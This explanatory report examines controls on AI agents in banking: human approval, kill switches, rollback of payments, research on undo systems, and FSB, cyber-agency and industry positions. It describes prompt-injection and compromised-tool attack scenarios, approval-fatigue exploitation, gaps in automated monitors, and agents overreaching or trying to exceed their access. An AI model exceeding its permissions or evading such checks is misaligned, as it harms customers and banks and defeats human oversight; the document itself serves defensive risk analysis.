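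Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not harm their own projects. A bank employee releasing real money may be more careful, and may find a payment easier to judge than a technical command. The exact percentages therefore probably do not apply to payments, but the effect of repetition may well apply.

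People also avoid permission requests they find tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent started in a mode that skips them. Stephen T warns that attackers could exploit this fatigue by sending many harmless requests until reviewers approve without looking, then sending a harmful one. This scenario is plausible, but it is not a reported case.

### Fewer reviews, chosen by risk

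Supporters of human approval reply that firms ask for it too often. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation* (2026), another submission to the FSB, recommends that whether an agent must stop and ask should depend on how serious, reversible and sensitive the action is, and whether it affects outsiders. A firm might prohibit some actions, require one or two approvals for others and leave the rest to automated controls. The FSB's June draft likewise suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a set value.

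Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a day. Reviewing each for two minutes would take more than 33 hours. If staff reviewed only payments that go to new payees, exceed £5,000 or lack a matching order, they might have 40 to check. They could spend ten minutes on each and finish in under seven hours.

Anthropic's data gives this argument some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people seem to engage more with decisions about a whole piece of work. But a user may reject a plan out of preference, without seeing any danger in it. The experiment also suggests that cutting the number of requests is not enough, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

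A review process therefore also has to make reviewers examine what they approve. ESMA recommends that traders take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. FINRA suggests that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor check those reasons. JPMorganChase proposes examining approval patterns for signs of rubber-stamping. A bank could measure rubber-stamping directly by occasionally adding false payments that the system will never release and recording how many the reviewers catch.

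The automated checks also have weaknesses. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In an early evaluation, it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the check with synthetic examples, and improvements cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

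Risk-based triggers can also miss errors that look ordinary. In the earlier worked example, the agent sent 5% of its payments to the wrong supplier, but all were for normal amounts and went to known companies, so the triggers above might have missed them all. If staff had also checked one random payment a minute, they would have reached a wrong one after 20 minutes on average, and within an hour in about 95% of cases. If the reviewer had recognised the error and stopped the agent after an hour, the gross loss would have been £180,000 instead of £720,000.

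### What a stop control must reach

A stop control, often called a kill switch, halts an agent or withdraws its access. Some operate automatically. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, stops and prompts the user for instructions after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, the software ends the agent's process. A bank could similarly halt a payment agent after several rejected payments, since repeated rejections may mean the agent is trying to get around a limit.

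Stopping the main program may leave much of the agent running. Suppose staff notice strange payments at 10:00 and shut down the payment agent. Its two sub-agents run as separate processes, so they keep working with a token that expires at 10:50. An intruder who controls one of them and releases ten payments a minute, averaging £2,000 each, can send £1 million by then. Another 40 payments are queued for release at noon.

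To stop an agent, the bank should first have the payment system reject every request from the agent and its sub-agents. The token issuer then cancels their tokens and ends any open sessions. Next, staff halt the running jobs, disable any schedule that would restart them, and hold the queued payments. To do this quickly, the bank needs an up-to-date record of which sub-agents the agent created and what access it gave them.

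Cancelling a token may not take effect everywhere immediately. Some systems check only that a token is genuine and has not expired, not whether the issuer has cancelled it. Stephen T recommends checking for cancellation when the agent acts, and argues that "deactivating the agent while its tokens remain live is not deactivation". In the same submission, Stephen T asks firms to set a maximum time between deciding to stop an agent and fully deactivating it, and to practise meeting that limit.

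An abrupt halt can do damage too. It might stop a trading agent that has bought shares but not yet hedged against a fall in their price, or a payment agent that has marked an invoice as paid but not yet sent the money. JPMorganChase suggests that, where appropriate, an agent should be able to pause, return to a known safe state or hand its work to a person. A bank could have a full stop for suspected intrusions and a milder control that removes only the permission to pay. Staff might be quicker to use the milder control when they are unsure, but neither control can recover money that has already been sent.

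### How ready US banks are

In a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, 34.35% of respondents said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", according to the company's press release (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* takes its figure from the same survey, but suggests that most US banks could not stop a faulty AI system.

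The 72% figure combines two answers to a different question. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was "least prepared". The options were regulatory reporting of AI failures, kill-switch protocols, customer remediation and preparedness for adversarial attacks. Regulatory reporting received 37.83% of the answers and kill-switch protocols 34.35%, which add up to the 72%.

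The share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%, because respondents were choosing the weakest of four areas. A bank could have chosen the kill switch despite having a well-tested one, if its other three areas were even stronger. It could also have had no kill switch but chosen reporting because it was even less prepared for that. Even if respondents had chosen at random, any two of the four options would together have received about half the answers.

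The respondents were also individuals rather than banks, and they answered about AI in general, including fraud-detection and credit models. A bank that is ready to switch off a fraud model may not be ready to stop an agent that has passed its access to other agents.

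## Undoing what an agent has done

Halting an agent does not undo the actions it has completed. A firm can attempt rollback, which means restoring systems and balances to their state before a faulty action. Success depends mostly on whether the effects have left the firm. The research on rollback for AI agents consists of simulations, and the two banking cases below involved people and ordinary software rather than AI agents.

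### Which actions a firm can reverse

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), which proposes a design for software that runs agents, defines an action as reversible if the system can restore the earlier state from a recent saved copy without anyone else's help. Only the first three of the seven actions in this table meet that definition.

| Action | How the firm can undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
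| Draft payment | Delete it | Nothing, if nobody has acted on it |
| Internal ledger entry | Post an opposite entry | Reports produced in between |
| Database change | Put the old value back | Decisions based on the wrong value |
| Card refund | Cancel it before processing, or ask the customer to repay | The money, if the customer refuses |
| Instant payment | Ask the recipient's bank to return it | The money, if the recipient refuses or has spent it |
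| Executed trade | Make the opposite trade | Fees and any change in price |
| Disclosed data | Ask the recipient to delete it | Whatever the recipient read or copied |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action in a similar way. It rates drafts as fully reversible, writing to internal records as reversible and moving funds as irreversible. It also rates regulatory filings as irreversible "with legal effect", so an agent can do something irreversible without moving money.

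### Settlement finality

Settlement finality is the point after which the sender alone cannot legally reverse a payment or trade. A bank may be able to cancel a payment before that point, but afterwards it usually needs the recipient's agreement or a court order. Finality protects recipients such as suppliers, who can ship goods without worrying that the buyer's bank will take the money back. Instant payments typically become final within seconds. Shares settle later, but an executed trade already binds both sides, so a broker that bought by mistake generally has to sell the shares at the current price.

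Restoring a database does not reverse the effects of an agent's actions outside it. Suppose an agent paying an invoice sends £18,400 to the wrong account at 10:00, and the bank restores its records from a copy made at 9:59. The bank's database will show the money as unspent, but the recipient will still have it. The restored records will also show the invoice as unpaid, so the agent may pay it again. Similarly, restoring a customer file does not remove leaked copies of it.

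Two mistakes at Citigroup illustrate the difference. In August 2020, the bank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent them about $900 million, mostly its own money. The three people who prepared and approved the payment thought their settings in the loan software would keep the principal inside the bank.

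Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. Revlon owed them that money but did not have to repay it until 2023. A federal judge in New York ruled in February 2021 that the lenders could keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, partly because the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked whether the payment was a mistake.

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported the following year. Two employees missed the error. A third noticed it 90 minutes after the bank posted the credit, and the bank reversed the credit within hours. The credit was about 90,000 times as large as the Revlon payment, but it was an entry in Citigroup's own ledgers and no money left the bank.

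### Four ways to keep an action reversible

A snapshot is a saved copy of data at one moment. To roll back, the system discards the current data and loads the copy. This can be fast inside one machine. *Cordon* (2026), a system that groups an agent's tool calls into transactions, rolled back file changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds over 15 trials. But restoring a snapshot also erases correct changes made since it was taken. If a bank discovered a bad payment at 10:30 and restored its whole ledger to how it stood at 9:59, it would lose its record of every other payment made in those 31 minutes. Snapshots therefore suit a single record or a test system better than a shared ledger.

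Staging holds an action back until the rest of the task has succeeded. When the agent calls the email tool, for example, the software saves the message and tells the agent that it is queued. If a later step fails, the software discards the message. But the agent cannot use a result that does not exist yet, such as a recipient's reply.

With delayed release, the bank holds an action for a fixed time after it passes every check, so that staff can cancel it. The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the problem. In the earlier worked example, staff took 240 minutes to notice that an agent was paying the wrong suppliers. A one-hour hold would have let them cancel the last 90 wrong payments, worth £180,000, but the other £540,000 would already have left the bank.

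A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one, such as posting an opposite ledger entry or cancelling a booking. Software engineers use the term "saga" for a series of steps that each have a compensating action. If one step fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The result may differ from the original state, for example because a hotel charges a cancellation fee or because a compensating action itself fails.

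### A five-step account change that fails at step four

Suppose a business customer asks a bank to replace its current account, and the bank gives the job to an agent. The fourth step, moving eight direct debits, fails at the sixth because the company that collects it rejects the new account.

| Step | State when the task fails | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the new account | Done | Close the new account |
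| 2. Move the £40,000 balance | Done | Move the remaining balance back |
| 3. Link the debit card to the new account | Done | Link the card to the old account |
| 4. Move eight direct debits | Five moved, three not | Move the five back |
| 5. Close the old account and email the customer | Not started | None needed |

Stopping the agent at this point would leave the customer worse off than before it began. Three direct debits still draw on the old account, which is empty, so the next bill will go unpaid.

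The bank could finish the job by getting the sixth company to accept the new account and then moving the last three debits. If that is not possible, recovery software undoes the completed steps in reverse order. It moves the five debits back, links the card to the old account, returns the balance and closes the new account.

The balance may have changed in the meantime. If the customer spent £300 by card after step three, the software has to return £39,700, and an instruction to move back £40,000 would fail or overdraw the new account. A snapshot from before step one would show the full £40,000 and no purchase, even though the bank owes the shop £300.

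The agent also leaves the email and the closure until last because they are the hardest steps to undo. If it had emailed the customer first, the bank would have had to explain a false confirmation.

### What the log has to record

To move the right five debits back, the recovery software needs a record of which ones the agent moved. A useful log entry for each debit would include:

- the agent or sub-agent that made the change, and the time
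- the tool call and its inputs
- the old value and the new one
- the authority for the change, meaning the customer's request, the permission used and any approval.

The software can restore an old value only if the log entry records it. Staff also need the entry to identify the agent, so they can find other changes a faulty agent made, and to record the authority for the change, so they can separate changes the customer wanted from those an intruder caused.

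The software should write the log entry before the tool runs and update it afterwards, so that a crash in between leaves a trace. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Staff also need to compare the log with records from outside the firm. Ren and colleagues follow a fictional Nvidia trade in which the agent's records show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. They found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

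### Tests of undo systems for agents

Few researchers have built rollback for agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, found some rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had mechanisms to undo effects outside the agent, such as payments.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles outside effects. A developer labels each tool by how reversible its effects are. Atomix runs calls to reversible tools at once and keeps a compensating action ready for each. It holds calls to irreversible tools, such as those that send email or transfer money, and tells the agent that they are queued. Once the agent has finished a group of related actions, Atomix checks that no earlier work on the same records is still under way, and then releases the held calls. If something fails, it discards the held calls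 and runs the compensating actions for those already made.

The researchers tested Atomix on simulated retail customer service tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4.1 and a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. It completed 53% with a method that restores a saved checkpoint and replays the work, and between 0% and 7% with most of the other methods. The fault rate was deliberately high, so these figures do not predict how often an agent would recover in normal use.

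Atomix had a clearer advantage over checkpoints on irreversible actions. In 500 trials where the agent's task failed and an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none. Checkpoint replay sent 200 and compensating actions alone sent 400, since a sent email cannot be taken back. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent none. All of them delivered the 500 valid emails in a parallel test.

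The protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately gave the email tool a label other than "irreversible", 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Atomix also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If a bank releases two linked payments and the second fails, the first has still gone out.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach, which starts by logging every tool call. After a failure, RAC retries, then looks for another tool, and finally undoes all completed calls in reverse order. Developers can specify which tool undoes which, or RAC can use a language model to work this out. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases in customer-service tests, but declining a task and leaving no side effects also counted as success.

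In a harder test, the agent had to cancel two flight bookings after a third booking failed. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with the stronger GPT-5.4. Three runs per model are too few to rank the models, but they provide no evidence that a stronger model makes rollback reliable.

RAC also assumes that a tool with no known compensating action has no side effects. Perera and colleagues made this assumption so that harmless functions, such as printing text, would not cause errors. In a bank it could be dangerous, because an instant payment has no compensating action either, so RAC would skip it during a rollback.

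The timing of a failure matters as much as the recovery method. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each simulated business task twice, once normally and once with a fault. When a change went through but its confirmation was lost, two small Llama models recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could complete without the fault. The study then tested two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, on four tasks with faults at three different moments. The table gives the share of normally successful runs that recovered.

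| When the fault occurred | Retry after any error | Retry with a unique reference | Check what happened, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Partway through | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before confirmation | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

A fault partway through a change, like the one in the account example, was the hardest to repair. Checking first solved only one of the four tasks. In the other three, the check either could not detect the half-finished change or offered no way to fix it.

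Unique references did little at first because many of the simulated systems ignored them. When the researchers made every system recognise repeated requests, recovery from lost confirmations across all tasks rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. A bank may therefore gain more from changing its payment system than from choosing a better model. However, the test had only 12 tasks and one fault per run, and a real outage could cause several faults at once.

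### When other agents have acted on a false record

Correcting a record does not correct the decisions based on it. Suppose an agent at a lender records an applicant's annual income as £240,000 instead of £24,000. A second agent raises the applicant's credit limit, the applicant spends £8,000, and a third agent includes the new limit in the day's risk report. The lender can quickly restore the right income, but it still has to lower the limit, correct the report and decide how the customer will repay the £8,000.

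To find those later decisions, the lender needs to know who read the false record as well as who wrote it, but many logs record only changes. Ren and colleagues say that finding every decision affected by a corrupted input is an open problem. They cite a test of methods for tracing failures in tasks involving several agents. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

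Another agent may also have updated the same record after the faulty change. If a colleague's agent has since recorded the applicant's pay rise to £26,000, restoring the old £24,000 would erase a correct value. Recovery software therefore has to check for later changes to a record before restoring it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

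These problems, along with settlement finality, help explain why the FSB's June draft warns that people may find it "difficult or impossible" to override or remedy an agent's unauthorised actions. The draft also says that a firm may be unable to return to an earlier version of an AI model after an update. Even if it could, restoring the older model would not reverse a payment that the newer one had sent.

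### Granting permissions by reversibility

A firm can decide how much freedom to give an agent based on which of the agent's mistakes the firm could undo. The payment agent could create drafts and add notes to the ledger on its own, with a log and a check at the end of the day. For payments to outside accounts, the bank could require staging, a delay or human approval, and cap the total at an amount it can afford to lose.

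Several recent designs build in this rule. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, and by default refers any call in class R2 or higher to a person before it runs. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses reversibility to set how strict the other checks are. If the evidence for an action is doubtful, the system might allow a reversible action and monitor it, but refer an irreversible one to a person.

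The same tool can need different permissions depending on what it acts on. A transfer between two of the bank's own accounts is easy to reverse, but a transfer of the same amount to a stranger may not be. A database change can be undone only while a good copy exists, so an agent that can edit the database should not also be able to delete its backups.

Compensating actions, such as cancelling payments, reopening accounts and reversing ledger entries, also need permissions. Granting these to an agent lets it do more, and an intruder could misuse them. A bank could instead grant them to separate recovery software. *POLAR* (2026) describes an existing system, STRATUS, in which a dedicated undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them.

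Actions that can be reversed one at a time may not be reversible in bulk. In the earlier example, the agent made 360 wrong payments. If staff needed 20 minutes to trace and recall each one, the work would take 120 hours, and recipients could spend the money in the meantime. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) proposes that when a bank accepts a payment, it check and reserve the capacity to recover it, as well as the payment's share of any common limit. It also warns against treating all recovery capacity as interchangeable, since a team that can correct ledger entries may not be able to recall a foreign payment.

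*Can You Undo It?* presents reversibility as an addition to severity checks and limits. Reversibility does not measure harm. An email confirming a meeting is irreversible but usually harmless, and asking staff to approve every one would encourage them to approve by habit. A reversible change can do serious damage before anyone corrects it. If an agent set every customer's card limit to zero, the bank could restore the limits from a copy, but customers would be unable to pay by card until it did.

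## What regulators ask and what firms say they can do

Financial authorities support most of the controls described so far, including narrow permissions, approvals, stop controls and logs. But their advice on AI agents is mostly voluntary, and the binding rules on access to banks' systems largely predate such agents.

### The FSB's draft guidance

In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 "sound practices" for AI and described them as a menu for firms. Most of its advice on agents comes under human oversight and cyber risk. The table applies that advice to the invented payment agent. The examples in the middle column are illustrative and do not come from the FSB.

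| What the draft suggests | What it could mean for the payment agent | What the bank has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for agents and sub-agents | The sub-agent can read one invoice and nothing else | What each task requires |
| Access that changes with context | The agent can't pay if its request comes from an unfamiliar server | Which signals matter |
| Prohibited actions | The agent can never edit suppliers' bank details | Which actions to prohibit |
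| Human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value | Staff release any payment above £5,000 | The value |
| Restricted direct access to payment systems | The agent drafts payments, and staff release them all | Which agents to restrict |
| Monitoring of tool use | Staff get an alert if the agent opens customer files | What counts as normal use |

The two rows on payments would set very different limits on an agent. In the earlier intrusion example, an intruder could still send £1.5 million in 10 minutes through an agent that needed approval only for payments above £5,000. If staff had to release every payment, the intruder could send nothing without them. But at the agent's normal pace, staff would have to review 1,800 payments an hour and would probably approve most of them by habit.

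With context-based access, a system grants or withdraws permissions in real time, based on signals such as location, behaviour and device security. This can help against a thief who uses a stolen token from another computer. It does less against hidden instructions in an invoice, because an agent that follows them still runs on its usual server at its usual time.

The FSB suggests monitoring for agents that query databases they don't need or open more customer records than the task requires. It also suggests recording each tool the agent used, its reasoning at each decision and how it judged its own success. The record of tool calls is probably the most useful of these, since a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong.

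The draft describes several forms of human oversight and suggests "human-in-command" for highly autonomous systems such as agents. Under this approach, people decide how much autonomy an agent has and set its limits. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* attributes this choice to the difficulty of reviewing every decision as agents multiply. Other AI systems might do much of the monitoring and alert staff to problems. The FSB says firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

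### The final version and its legal status

In its final report, published on 15 October, the FSB called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and added risk-based triggers for human approval, which could cover small payments to new payees as well as large payments. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of feedback, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls involved.

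The FSB also dropped the idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase several respondents had criticised. The comparison was somewhat useful because firms already have procedures for giving employees access when they join and removing it when they leave. But it could also encourage a bank to give an agent the same permissions as a clerk, which is one way agents end up with more access than they need. In the final text, the FSB instead warns that agents may interpret their goals "in unexpected ways".

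DIGIT reports that the FSB also revised its advice on documentation, transparency and suppliers. The practices remain voluntary, and a firm that adopts them still has to follow local law.

Supervisors may nevertheless use the practices as a benchmark. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a briefing on the draft, the law firm Skadden says it expects the practices to influence supervision and advises firms to compare their own controls with them.

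That influence may vary by country. Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FSB committee responsible for the consultation, is also the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. In July she called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

### Stricter advice from cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, six government cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For repetitive work, the agencies also suggest considering whether to cut or drop a low-value process, which may be safer than giving it to an agent.

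Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what financial firms want agents to do. The payment agent moves money, and the fraud agent in the FSB's draft works with patterns in customers' transactions. The FSB, by contrast, says it does not intend to influence which AI technologies firms adopt, and warns that avoiding AI could limit a firm's ability to detect fraud.

The difference probably reflects each group's responsibilities. The cyber agencies advise governments and operators of critical infrastructure on security, while the FSB also considers how well financial firms work. A bank could follow both by starting its agents on low-risk tasks and requiring a reason for each permission it adds later.

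The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted identity, which delays detection.

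In another of their scenarios, a customer support agent keeps relying on authorisation decisions made at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling tool exploits those old decisions to reach account functions, then moves on to agents that handle billing and refunds. The systems could have refused some of the calls if they had checked the agent's permissions at each request. Both scenarios illustrate how wide access can enlarge an attack, but they aren't evidence of how often such attacks happen.

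The agencies also advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Until security practices and tests mature, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*. Delaying payments to new payees would fit that advice.

### What existing rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies since January 2025. It requires firms to allow only the access to their data and systems that legitimate, approved activities need, though it does not mention AI agents.

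Detailed standards under DORA require least privilege and restrict shared accounts. They also require firms to separate duties so that nobody holds a combination of access rights that could let them bypass controls. An agent that can both edit suppliers' bank details and pay those suppliers has such a combination.

These duties concern access to systems, so they appear to cover an agent's account as well as an employee's, but the timetable for reviews suits people better than agents. Firms must review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. DORA requires firms to remove unneeded access without undue delay, but if nobody notices a leftover permission, an agent could keep it for almost six months even on those systems.

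US supervisors have traditionally treated AI as a source of model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance that defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The regulators asked banks to validate their models and monitor the results, but the guidance was not binding.

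This approach suits a credit score better than an agent. A validator might confirm that the payment agent reads 99.9% of invoices correctly without checking whether it can also edit bank details. A review of the agent's permissions therefore needs to accompany model validation.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued technology risk guidelines in 2021 that include least privilege and separation of duties. They also include a "never alone" principle, which is meant to stop anyone from carrying out sensitive system functions alone. The principle refers to staff, but if a bank applied it to agents, the payment agent could not both prepare and release a payment.

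In November 2025, MAS proposed further guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but it can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk.

Rules on trading controls set more specific requirements than any of these, but only for trading.

### The industry's case for flexibility

The largest firms do not object to the controls themselves. In its response to the FSB, JPMorganChase supports least privilege, limits on the systems an agent can reach, and a named person accountable for each agent. It argues that an agent differs from an ordinary service account because it chooses which tools to use, so a system should check what the agent proposes to do, and on whose authority, before the action takes effect. The bank also recommends recording how authority passes from one agent to another.

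JPMorganChase objects to a uniform set of controls for every agent. It wants firms to choose controls based on their own risk assessments, and it prefers guidance that gives examples over guidance that sets fixed technical requirements.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents three large trade associations in Europe, Asia and the US, takes a similar view. GFMA (2026) asks the FSB to make clear that its case studies and lists of controls are optional, so that supervisors do not treat them as requirements.

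One of GFMA's examples is micro-segmentation, which divides a network into many small, isolated parts. This can stop an intruder from moving between systems, but in a large bank it is complex and may leave gaps or interrupt services. GFMA wants firms to be able to show that they limit an intruder's movement in other ways.

Recent tests of agents give the industry's argument some support. A fixed technical list could become outdated, as AgentDojo's attacks have, and firms might keep spending money on it even then.

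A bank that sets controls in proportion to risk could still overlook excessive permissions if it classifies its agents by purpose alone. GFMA says that low-risk and internal productivity uses should need less documentation, validation and senior oversight. But the invented room-booking agent was an internal productivity tool, and it could read every employee's email. The factors GFMA suggests for judging a use's importance include its purpose, scale and autonomy, but not how much data or how many systems the agent can reach. Elsewhere, however, GFMA says that controls should reflect an agent's ability to use tools and take action.

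*Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), by the European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), describes an attacker who manipulates a customer service agent into using its refund tool to send a large sum to an outside account. To prevent this, EFR suggests a policy engine, which is software that applies fixed rules outside the model. The engine would block any refund that changed the recipient's account number or exceeded an approved amount, and the firm would log every attempt.

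The controls in EFR's paper are voluntary, and the group was still seeking its members' views before promoting the controls more widely. Even so, the paper suggests that firms can describe specific controls for agents. The firms disagree with stricter respondents mainly over whether regulators should require such controls.

### Dependence on suppliers

JPMorganChase says that a firm using another company's agent may depend on that company for the information and technical features it needs to control the agent. According to GFMA, most of the large language models that financial firms use come from a few suppliers, which do not share their training data, testing methods or validation data. Firms may lack the bargaining power to demand more information, and switching suppliers can be difficult.

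GFMA says each major supplier tends to have its own safety controls and audit logs, so a bank that uses several may have to build separate monitoring for each one. EFR warns that a supplier's model update could change how agents behave or weaken controls at many firms.

These are good reasons to doubt that a bank can guarantee how a model will behave, but they do less to justify giving an agent wide permissions. A bank can make its own payment system reject payments above £25,000 without seeing the model's training data. Firms have a stronger case when the supplier also runs the system the agent acts on, or offers only broad access tokens, because the bank may then be unable to narrow the agent's access without giving up the product.

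JPMorganChase wants policymakers to expect suppliers to maintain minimum controls and share enough information with their customers, but it wants flexibility for banks. The difference is partly justified, because a missing control at one supplier can affect many banks, and perhaps no single bank can fix it. Suppliers could reply that fixed requirements would become outdated for them too.

Regulators do not always have direct authority over these suppliers. GFMA notes that the UK has a regime for third parties critical to the financial system, but that financial rules elsewhere often do not apply to suppliers directly. Under DORA, a financial firm that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations, even if it has little power to change the supplier's product.

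### The case for controls that examiners can test

Some respondents wanted the FSB to go further. Stephen T, the independent fraud specialist who called for a maximum time to deactivate an agent, proposed five additions meant to turn each aspiration into "an examinable control". Another respondent wanted firms to revalidate high-risk agents after any material change to the model, prompt, tools or permissions, and to test them with automated attacks between revalidations.

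DX Research Group's *Response to Consultation* argues that firms should also consider the integrity of an agent's mandate, meaning the limits, market data, memory and tool definitions it works from. Testing only the language model could miss a fault in any of these. For example, if someone changed a trading agent's position limit from £100,000 to £1 million, the model might follow its mandate and still take far too much risk.

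The table illustrates how a regulator could make four common controls measurable. These measures are examples and do not come from the respondents.

| Control | General commitment | Result an examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access it needs | Share of its permissions not used in the past 90 days |
| Human approval | Staff review high-risk payments | Share of planted false payments that staff reject |
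| Monitoring | The firm watches for unusual tool use | Minutes until staff notice a planted query outside the agent's task |
| Stop control | The firm can halt the agent | Minutes until every connected system rejects its requests |

Measures like these would leave the choice of technology to the bank, which could meet a five-minute deactivation target with short-lived tokens, a central block in the payment system or both. The results would also help the bank estimate its possible losses, since the time taken to notice and stop an agent determines T in the loss formula.

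Firms could still game the measures or misread them. A bank that practised stopping an agent on a day it chose would probably look faster than it would be in a real incident at night. A permission that looks unused might be one the agent needs only at the end of the year. Banks would also be hard to compare, because a 10-minute delay in stopping an agent matters far more if the agent sends payments than if it summarises research.

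Regulators and firms are closer than they may appear. GFMA itself says that supervisors should judge human oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. A regulator could require each firm to set its own target, test whether it meets that target and report the result, while letting the firm choose the technology. The risk, as with the US market access rule for brokers, is that some firms would set unreasonable targets.

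### What firms have put in place

JPMorganChase says that banks are "moving deliberately" with agents and describes a framework it is building "to support more advanced agentic AI capabilities in the future". In its response, the bank explains what it considers good practice but does not report how many of its agents already have their own identity, how often it tests its stop controls or how quickly those controls work.

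The bank also says many practices for governing agents are "nascent and are not yet uniformly implemented". GFMA uses the same words in its response, dated a day earlier. JPMorganChase says it supports many of the trade associations' comments, so the two statements are probably not independent evidence. Neither response says which controls are most often missing.

The FSB's case studies, such as the bank whose analysts approve every fraud rule, provide a little more detail. But the FSB doesn't name the firms and chose the cases to illustrate good practice, so these firms probably look better than the industry overall. The life insurer's tests suggest that at least some firms check whether agents will try to exceed their access.

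JPMorganChase and GFMA both had a reason to stress that these practices are new, since this supports their case against fixed requirements. But if firms have not applied the practices uniformly to the agents they have deployed, some of those agents are probably working without controls that the industry recommends.
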